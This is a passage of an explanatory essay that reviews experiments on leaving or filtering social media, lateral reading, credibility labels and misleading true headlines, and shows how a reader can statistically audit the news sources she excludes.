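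The researchers gave people two tests. In the first, people had to tell recent news events from invented ones, and those who had left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower. They were less likely to know, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. In the second, people had to tell true statements from false ones that were circulating at the time, about subjects such as COVID-19 and electoral fraud. Those who had left Facebook scored 0.042 standard deviations higher on this test. College graduates outscored other people by 0.54 standard deviations on the first test and 0.57 on the second, so the loss was about 18% of the graduates' advantage and the gain about 7%.

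People who left Facebook were less likely to believe that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots, but no less likely to believe the true statements, so they hadn't simply become more distrustful. A defender of filtering would hope for this result. However, unlike the loss of news knowledge, this gain could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested. Leaving Instagram had no detectable effect on knowledge overall.

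Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had run a smaller experiment, with 2,897 people, before the 2018 midterm elections. They published it in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Allcott and colleagues compare the two sets of results, here in standard deviations:

| Effect of leaving Facebook | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News knowledge | Similar fall to 2020 | −0.098 |
| Division between the parties on issues | −0.10 | No detectable change |
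| Hostility between the parties | −0.06, could be chance | −0.03, could be chance |

In 2018, people who left Facebook became less informed but also less divided. In 2020 they became less informed without a clear benefit. The researchers suggest that leaving Facebook makes less difference during a presidential election, because people encounter so much politics elsewhere, or that the two surveys asked about issues on which people's views respond differently.

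Some people's views may also have shifted in 2020 even though the average did not change. Strong Democrats who left Facebook moved further from the Republican position on issues, while strong Republicans who left seemed to move closer to the Democratic one, though the Republican change could be due to chance. Both groups may therefore have shifted in the same direction. Measuring how far apart the parties are can't reveal such a shift or whether either group became more accurate.

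### Removing one kind of content

A less drastic experiment keeps people on a platform but removes the material most likely to mislead them. On WhatsApp in Brazil, much of that material is video, images and audio forwarded between chats. In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues tested the effect of going without it. More than 700 WhatsApp users took part in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election, according to *Reducing Exposure to Misinformation* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

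The cut reduced people's exposure to false rumours but had only limited effects on their beliefs and on political polarisation. The rumours may still have harmed the people who heard them. Suppose a rumour persuades 10 of every 100 people who hear it, and the cut reduces the share who hear it from 40% to 25%. Belief in the rumour would then fall by 1.5 percentage points across the whole group. If the experiment had 350 people in each group and about a quarter of them believed the rumour, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6 points. Asking about several rumours makes the estimate more precise, but an effect this small would still be hard to detect.

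In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts, which users pass on from someone else, from the Facebook feeds of a random set of consenting Americans for three months around the 2020 election. The R Street Institute puts reshares at about a quarter of the posts people see.

Guess and colleagues found that people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. Their beliefs and opinions didn't detectably change, but they knew less about current events. People who left Facebook had also become less informed about current events.

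Indiscriminate cuts tend to remove mostly sound stories, because little of the news people read comes from unreliable sites. The share was about 3% for Robertson and colleagues' participants in 2018. Suppose a reader sees 100 stories, 97 sound and 3 false, and removes a third of them without regard to quality. She avoids one false story and misses about 32 sound ones, which is worthwhile only if the false story would have done a great deal of harm. A filter improves on this only to the extent that the stories it removes are worse than those it keeps.

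Political advertisements look like a better source to remove, because their makers are openly trying to persuade. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing them before the 2020 election. The Facebook sample had 36,906 people. A Cato Institute brief on the study concludes that the advertisements had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes. Voters in a presidential election may already know most of what a campaign wants to tell them, so this is weak evidence about how a skilful article on an unfamiliar subject affects a layperson.

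### Unfollowing a few accounts

People who filter what they read are more likely to drop a few sources than a whole platform. The closest test of dropping a few sources is *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, by Rathje and colleagues. In two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 people, they gave Twitter users an incentive to unfollow extremely partisan influencers. Participants kept the rest of their feeds.

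Those who unfollowed the influencers felt 23.5% more favourable towards the other party than the control group did. For example, if the control group's average rating were 20 degrees out of 100, theirs would be about 25. The effect lasted at least six months. Participants also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds, and they used Twitter as much as before.

The effect lasted much longer than the one on Fox viewers who watched CNN, most of whom had returned to their old opinions within two months. Inertia may explain part of the difference. An account stays unfollowed until the person chooses to follow it again, whereas continuing to watch a second channel takes effort every day.

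The finding on accuracy covers the news that people engaged with, not what they believed. A reader can share fewer false stories simply because fewer reach her. The same limit applies to research on Twitter's ban of more than 70,000 accounts that spread false information, which followed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. George Washington University's *New Study Finds Banning Fake News Traffickers Online Improved Public Discourse* (2024) reports that people who had followed those accounts and stayed on Twitter then posted less misinformation. That study also wasn't an experiment, and much else changed in American politics that month.

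One recent study does report a large improvement in the accuracy of people's beliefs. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that showed people their own timelines from X (formerly Twitter). For one group the app hid posts by political leaders, and for another it also hid posts that mentioned them. After 28 days, both groups were about 0.42 standard deviations less susceptible to political rumours than a control group, and they knew more about recent events. Hostility between the parties didn't detectably change.

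That effect on belief is about ten times as large as the one Allcott and colleagues estimated for leaving Facebook altogether, and the details in Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, give several reasons to doubt it:

- The researchers recruited the control group in an earlier phase than the other two, so chance did not decide who was in it. The groups already differed at the start. On a test of judging headlines with pictures, the control group averaged 2.54 and the others 3.06 and 3.03.
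- People who joined later had more time to hear about the events in the quiz, such as the COP29 climate summit in November 2024.
- About half of the participants in each group dropped out before the final survey, which left 648.
- It isn't clear how much misinformation the app removed. The researchers report that it cut low-credibility content by nearly 6 percentage points of what people viewed, but also that such content made up only 0.4% of the political news in the control group's feeds.

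The researchers used statistical matching to make the groups more alike, but matching can't correct for differences they didn't measure. The study is weak evidence that hiding politicians makes people more accurate until someone repeats it with a control group recruited at the same time.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A post can also stay in the feed but appear so far down that few people reach it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or rejected democratic principles. They moved these posts down some participants' feeds in one experiment, with 727 people, and up in another, with 529. They admitted only people whose feeds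 were at least 5% political or social content, because the change would have made no difference to anyone else.

Changing how many hostile posts people saw shifted their warmth towards the other party by more than 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel warmer and have fewer negative emotions, and seeing more had the opposite effects. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. The researchers compare the size of the shift to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility.

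Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people. For six months around the same election, a browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, using one of five methods. One method, which moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged ones down, reduced hostility between the parties by 0.042 standard deviations. Another only moved constructive posts up, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Moving the insulting or outraged posts down may therefore have mattered, but the difference between the two methods could be chance.

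A third method left the hostile posts in place and added news from politically varied outlets. It reduced hostility toward political opponents by 0.044 standard deviations, so a reader who wants to feel less hostile might do as well by adding sources as by removing them. But people who got the extra news reported worse experiences on social media, while those who saw fewer toxic posts reported no clear change in theirs. People may find it easier to keep up a diet that removes unpleasant material than one that adds worthwhile material.

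None of the five methods detectably changed people's knowledge of the news or their well-being. The researchers couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the full effects may be larger. Still, there is no reason to expect a filter for hostility to improve accuracy much, because it can remove true posts and keep false ones. Koonin's essay on climate science would probably have passed such a filter, along with its errors about sea level.

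### What remains after the source has gone

A reader who drops a source keeps what it taught her and may also keep other sources she found through it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from an experiment with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. At the time, X offered a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a person followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added some from strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the feeds for about seven weeks.

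People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable than people who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

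Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Part of the asymmetry might also come from differences between the two sets of users, who had chosen different feeds before the experiment.

This makes the experiments on Facebook harder to interpret. When people leave a source and their opinions stay the same, the source may never have influenced them, or it may have influenced them in a way that leaving doesn't undo. An experiment that only removes the source can't show which. Platforms may also differ. In a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok." A reader who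 drops a website because it misled her should also look again at the writers and podcasts she discovered there.

### Filters that people choose for themselves

In nearly all these experiments, researchers decided what to remove and recruited people who agreed to it. For the 2020 study, Meta, which owns Facebook, showed invitations to 10.6 million of its users, and about one in 500 ended up in the main sample. People willing to give up Facebook for $150 may depend on it less than others do, or may already want to leave.

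People who decide for themselves which sources to remove may choose very differently from experimenters. Kaiser, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022), in *Partisan Blocking*, studied how people respond when someone they know shares misinformation on social media, and concluded that biased responses help to divide people's networks by party. Vaccari told Nieman Lab (2022) that people on the right are much less likely than others to block someone for having different politics. He speculated that left-wing users may have grown used to blocking right-wing contacts because they expect those contacts to share misinformation. If so, some of them began by filtering for reliability and gradually came to filter for agreement, because they treated a person's politics as a sign of inaccuracy.

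*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested nudges on people who followed misinformation accounts on social media and found that they didn't change whom people followed. The people who would benefit most from filtering may be the least interested in it.

Few participants in most of these samples read much misleading content. Stray and colleagues point out that most users rarely encounter it, so removing it can have only a small average effect. We can infer little from that average about the minority who read a lot of it. Suppose 5% of participants visit unreliable sites every day, and a filter would make each of them 20 percentage points less likely to believe some falsehood. The average belief in the whole sample would fall by only one point. Researchers could learn more by recruiting only heavy readers of such sites, much as Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people with enough politics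 in their feeds.

The experiments provide even less evidence about entrenchment, because none of their main results shows whether people on a reduced diet respond less to strong contrary evidence than people on their usual one. The closest evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues, who found that people who left Facebook came to trust political information from Facebook slightly less, by 0.040 standard deviations, while their trust in other news sources stayed the same. They may have been right to trust it less, given what circulates there. But a reader who distrusts a source because she has left it will also be slower to believe it when it reports something true that she has missed.

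A planned experiment in many countries will probably not settle whether filtering what people read protects their beliefs or entrenches them. Its four main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups, and well-being, according to *Deactivation Experiment* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

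## Rules for filtering and how to check them

In nearly all the removal experiments, researchers chose what people would stop seeing. A reader who filters her own reading has to choose a rule, and any rule will shut out some material that would have helped her and let in some that misleads her. She can filter by conclusion, by reputation, by method, or by topic and volume.

| Rule | What it keeps out | What it wrongly keeps out | What gets through |
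|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Bad arguments for the rejected view | Good evidence for the rejected view | Bad arguments for the accepted view |
| Reputation | Sources known for false stories | Accurate reports from distrusted or unknown sources | Misleading reports from respected sources |
| Method | Sources that don't check, correct or sign their work | Accurate writers who skip the formalities | Careful reports that leave out awkward facts |
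| Topic and volume | Repetition, and subjects she has no use for | News that turns out to matter to her | Any errors in what she still reads |

Filtering by conclusion is easiest, because a headline usually shows which side an article is on, but it is also the most likely to hide evidence against the view it protects. Millar accepts that risk in the consensus rule for scientific questions, where agreement among experts is a sign of accuracy, but a reader who filters by her own opinion has no such sign that her view is accurate.

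A source's reputation is a useful shortcut when the source has earned it. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, showed British participants Facebook posts and asked whether the claims in them were scientifically valid. Two of the posts covered the same scientific article in similar words, one from BBC News, which most participants trusted, and one from the Daily Mail, which few did. Of those who saw the BBC post, 90.7% correctly called it valid, compared with 77.3% for the Daily Mail post. Some people apparently rejected a true report because it came from the Daily Mail.

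The company NewsGuard rates news sites largely by their methods. Its journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria, and a site needs 60 to pass. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* lists the points for each criterion, including 22 for not repeatedly publishing false content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. A site that failed both could still pass with exactly 60 if it met the other seven, which include correcting errors, labelling advertisements and naming the owner. An accurate but anonymous blog that met only those two criteria and the one for avoiding deceptive headlines would score 50 and fail.

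Those are extreme cases, and the ratings generally match other people's judgments fairly well. NewsGuard passes 99% of the mainstream sites on one research list and fails 88% of the sites on a list of fake-news publishers. It passes both CNN and Fox News, so a reader who used it would not be confined to one party's outlets.

### Critical ignoring

Judging sources takes attention, which is one of the things a filter is supposed to save. Someone who thinks hard about a worthless article has already given its publisher the attention it wanted, as Anastasia Kozyreva, Sam Wineburg, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig point out in *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (quoted at length in Nieman Lab's *What's the best way to deal with a flood of misinformation?*, 2022). They argue that schools should therefore teach critical ignoring as well as critical thinking. By critical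 ignoring they mean deliberately filtering out information to control what one sees and reduce one's exposure to false and low-quality material.

Kozyreva and colleagues recommend three techniques. The first, self-nudging, means changing your surroundings so that you need less willpower, for instance by setting a time limit on an app, deleting it or turning the screen grey. Self-nudging mainly limits how much you read, so it has the same drawback as other limits on volume. They cite the 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day but knew less about the news.

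The second is lateral reading, leaving an unfamiliar page to see what others say about whoever is behind it. Researchers identified it by watching professional fact-checkers, undergraduates at an elite university and historians with doctorates evaluate websites. Before reading an unfamiliar site, the fact-checkers opened new tabs to look up who ran it, and needed only a few seconds to decide whether to trust it.

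The third rule is to ignore malicious people, or "do not feed the trolls." Kozyreva and colleagues cite an estimate that 12 people were behind close to 65% of the anti-vaccine content posted to Facebook and Twitter in February and March 2021. If a few people produce most of the bad material, blocking them removes a lot of it with little effort. But a reader who calls a persistent critic a troll because she dislikes his conclusions is using an agreement filter.

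*Citizens Versus the Internet* gives a reason similar to Millar's for restricting sources: detecting and resisting every attempt at influence would take a "superhuman ability." But Kozyreva and colleagues admit that people need some knowledge to ignore the right things, because they have to recognise the signs of an untrustworthy source. A layperson often can't find those signs in an article itself, but lateral reading lets her use other people's knowledge.

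### Leaving the page to check it

Many teachers have used checklists instead. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* describes the CRAAP test, which has students examine a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. This approach is weak because the owner of a deceptive site controls most of what students examine. He can add a recent date, a professional design and a list of impressive credentials.

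Panizza and colleagues tested whether a short prompt could get people to read laterally. Before some participants saw a post, a pop-up advised them to look for information on other websites and to look past the first search results. Other participants could double their fee of £0.70 by judging the post correctly. The first experiment, with 2,384 people, used a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sources. The second, with 3,003, used only sources that most people didn't know. These are the percentages who judged the posts correctly:

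| | Familiar and unfamiliar sources | Unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 78.2% | 64.6% |
| Tips | 78.1% | 66.2% |
| Payment | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| Tips and payment | – | 72.9% |

The tips made little difference. In the second experiment they slightly improved a finer measure of accuracy, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, but that result was borderline. Payment helped more, so many people seem to have been capable of doing better without the tips but had no reason to make the effort. Participants spent a median of 33 seconds on a post with neither tips nor payment, and 58 seconds with both.

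Most people also didn't follow the advice. Among those who saw the tips in the first experiment, 20% used both techniques when they didn't know the source and 6.7% when they trusted it. The trial is therefore better evidence about what happens when a website recommends lateral reading than about how well the technique works for someone who uses it regularly.

Searching can even make people less accurate. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, most of them within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers had judged the same articles. The researchers encouraged or required some participants to search online before answering. Searching changed the percentage of people who called an article true by this many points:

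| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. As 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. Separate groups, using Google | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first and fifth experiments, searching made people more inclined to believe both true and false articles, so it did not clearly make them worse at telling the two apart. In the other three, belief rose more for false articles than for true ones. However, people in those three experiments judged the same article twice, so part of the rise could be due to the truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it again.

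In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly judged it true changed their answer to "false."

The fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. Belief in false articles rose when at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable news sites, but not when all of them came from very reliable sites. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because participants' own searches affected which links they saw. The search records suggest that people may have gone wrong by searching for the article's headline or web address. About 9% of searches did this, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

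One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 rules. Of the searches that put "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without that word did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so people who searched for it found sites that told the same story. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic or phrase that returns little credible information when searched. A reader who finds five sites telling the same story may think they are independent sources when all of them copied one article.

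Searching doesn't always backfire. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* measured how credible 104 people found misleading videos before and after they searched for information. The average rating of the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people doubted the videos before they searched, which may have affected what they looked for.

A search is more likely to help if the reader looks up the person or organisation behind a story, or describes the event in her own words, instead of pasting in the headline. It is also better to read through the list of results before opening any, as fact-checkers do. Aslett and colleagues didn't test these habits, but they would help her avoid the kinds of search that went worst in their study. If she finds only sites she has never heard of, she has little reason to become more certain either way. Waiting for a fact-check may not help, because fact-checkers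 never examine most false stories.

### Labels and practice

A browser extension can do some of the checking for a reader. Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested one in a separate trial in the summer of 2020, reported in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022). They asked a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's extension, which put a green shield beside links to reliable news sites and a red one beside links to unreliable sites. Of the 3,337 people who completed both surveys, 968 also let the researchers see which sites they visited.

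After three to four weeks, the labels had not detectably changed the average quality of people's news, their trust in the media, or their belief in false claims about COVID-19 and Black Lives Matter. The sample was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects. Most people also complied, and the extension was working for 95% of the group at the start and 80% at the end.

Most participants in the trial had little room to improve. More than 65% hadn't visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before it, and the average reliability score of the news people read was already 87.6 out of 100. Among the 10% with the worst news diets, the average score rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the labels stopped working. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but these are the people a reliability filter should help most.

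Inoculation is meant to prepare people for misinformation by having them practise on weakened examples of misleading techniques. In the online game *Bad News*, players attract followers by using six manipulative strategies. They are then supposed to recognise these strategies later, much as a vaccinated body recognises a virus.

Supporters point to studies in which players became more critical of manipulative messages. Critics worry that players may become more critical of everything. To settle this, researchers need to check whether players still believe true headlines as often as before.

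In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) tested two misinformation interventions with 459 Swedish students. Some classes played the game *Bad News*, some attended a fact-checking workshop that taught lateral reading, and others did neither. Earlier studies had found immediate or short-term benefits from both, with effect sizes between 0.3 and 0.7. Three months later, neither group had improved significantly more than the control group, and students from the workshop were no more likely to use search tools.

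Ratings by students who had played the game changed by less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, for the true tweet as well as the three false ones. The game doesn't seem to have made them more discerning or more distrustful. But the study could easily have missed a modest effect, because it used one school, four tweets and a control group of only 79, and the researchers couldn't fully control which classes did what.

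In the same study, students who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking, for example by rejecting the idea that people should ignore evidence against their fundamental beliefs, rated both true and false news as less reliable. Students who cared more about having credible news were better at accepting true stories but no better at rejecting false ones. Being sceptical and recognising good information seem to be partly separate skills.

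### True stories that mislead

In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune reported that "a healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and that American health officials were investigating why. Both statements were true. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline, which is all that most people on Facebook would have read, suggested that the vaccine had killed him.

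Some healthy people will die soon after any injection, even a harmless one. Suppose a million healthy adults get a salt water injection, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year. About 38 of them will die within two weeks. A newspaper could report each death accurately and frighten its readers without giving them any evidence against the injection. To judge whether it was dangerous, readers would need to know whether more people had died than usual.

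Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much harm such stories did. They showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured whether each one made readers less willing to be vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then multiplied each link's predicted effect by its number of views.

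Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw them. They accounted for 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The Tribune story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports estimates that, in total, flagged stories lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user and unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

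These totals are predictions about what people intended to do, and the researchers didn't observe whether anybody refused a vaccine because of a headline. Still, the gap is too wide for moderate errors in the estimates to close. Filtering by reputation would have done little to prevent this harm, because sites with low credibility ratings received only 5.1% of the views. A reader who blocked them all would still have seen the Tribune headline. Her best protection would have been to read the article or to ignore headlines about single cases.

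### When there is little falsehood to remove

If most of what people read is sound, they may lose more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, explore this with a simple model. They assume that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, and that people accept 60% of reliable stories and 30% of misinformation. They score people's information by subtracting the false stories accepted from the reliable ones accepted. For every 100 stories:

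95 × 0.60 − 5 × 0.30 = 57 − 1.5 = 55.5

If people accepted no misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5, to 57. Accepting 61% of reliable stories instead of 60% would raise it by 0.95, so an increase of about 1.6 percentage points in acceptance of reliable news would raise the score as much as rejecting all misinformation. The paper puts this figure at one percentage point, which is right only if misinformation makes up about 3% of the news or less, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

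The same formula shows how a source filter can leave a reader worse off. Suppose a filter removes all five false stories, and the reader doesn't replace anything it removes. She gains 1.5 points. But she loses 0.6 points on average for each reliable story the filter also removes, so she has a net loss if it removes more than two of the 95. She avoids this loss if she reads other reliable stories in their place, so replacing reliable stories can matter as much as removing false ones.

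Rejecting misinformation helps much more for the few people who read a lot of it. If half of someone's news were misinformation, her score would be 50 × 0.60 − 50 × 0.30, or 15. Rejecting all the misinformation would double it. To gain as much by trusting reliable news more, she would have to accept 90% of it instead of 60%.

The model gives every story the same weight, though believing one false story about a medicine could do more damage than missing fifty true ones about football. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true story could counter each false one, so accepting the true one would be worth as much. But the true story doesn't help a reader who never sees it. The model also classifies stories by their source, so someone who saw the Tribune headline and concluded that vaccines kill healthy doctors would improve her score.

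### Auditing an excluded source

A reader can test her reason for leaving a source out. Suppose she avoids an outlet because she believes that 40% of its checkable claims are false. She picks ten of those claims at random and compares them with court records, official statistics or the documents that the articles cite. If her belief is right, she should expect about four errors. The chances of finding very few are:

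No errors: 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%

One error: 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ = 4.0%

If 40% of the claims were false, she would find one error or none only 4.6% of the time. If she does find so few, she has good reason to reconsider.

The 4.6% is the probability of finding one error or none if 40% of the outlet's claims were false, not the probability that she was right about the outlet. To work that out, she has to say what else she thought possible. Suppose she was 80% sure that 40% of its claims were false, and thought that otherwise 5% were. If 5% were false, she would find one error or none 91% of the time. Her confidence in the 40% rate should therefore fall from 80% to about 17%.

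Checking ten claims can cast doubt on a very bad opinion of an outlet, but it can't show that the outlet is good. If 20% of the outlet's claims were false, she would still find one error or none 38% of the time. If 10% were false, she would find no errors in ten claims 35% of the time, but no errors in thirty claims only 4% of the time. A larger check is therefore worthwhile if she means to rely on the outlet.

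She can also get the answer she wants by choosing the claims badly. If she takes them from articles her friends have passed around, she will mostly see the outlet's worst mistakes, because those are what its opponents share. She should draw them from everything the outlet published in a given week and decide beforehand what counts as an error. For claims that are hard to call, she could ask someone with different politics to judge. A layperson may be unable to check a figure for ocean warming, but she can usually check whether the cited report contains it.

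She should then audit her favourite outlet the same way. If she finds two errors in ten at both, accuracy can't be her reason for reading one and avoiding the other, and she has probably been using an agreement filter without realising it.

The audit has serious gaps. Unless she weights the errors, a wrong middle initial counts as much as an invented crime, and the Tribune headline would have passed. The audit also can't detect omissions, so she needs a second list. She could collect ten well-established facts that help the outlet's political side and ten that hurt it, then search its archive for each. If it reported nine of the helpful facts and three of the harmful ones, she could infer little from its silence on bad news for its own side. She has to get the list from a source other than the outlet, as Sheeks's argument about bubbles implies.

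### Choosing company

Friends who read other things can tell a reader what her own sources have missed. But they can also be the most one-sided part of her information diet, as trusted friends were in Gentzkow and Shapiro's figures. The forum post that recommends tracing a belief to whoever passed it on treats a person's choice of company as her first defence, before knowledge or reasoning, because nobody has time to check everything they hear.

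The post advises spending time with people who care whether things are true, and being wary of groups that exist mainly to mock or hate another group. The author bets that small doses add up, so even a reader who only skims such a group's posts for the jokes will be affected. It offers no evidence for this, but the truth effect makes it plausible.

The post suggests judging people by how they handle claims, such as whether they can explain their reasoning and whether they admit mistakes. It also recommends keeping some people who think differently, even if they are less careful, and giving what they say less weight.

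A circle chosen this way could still agree about everything, because people who share your opinions tend to seem reasonable. One way to check is to try to remember the last time any of them said their own side had got something wrong.
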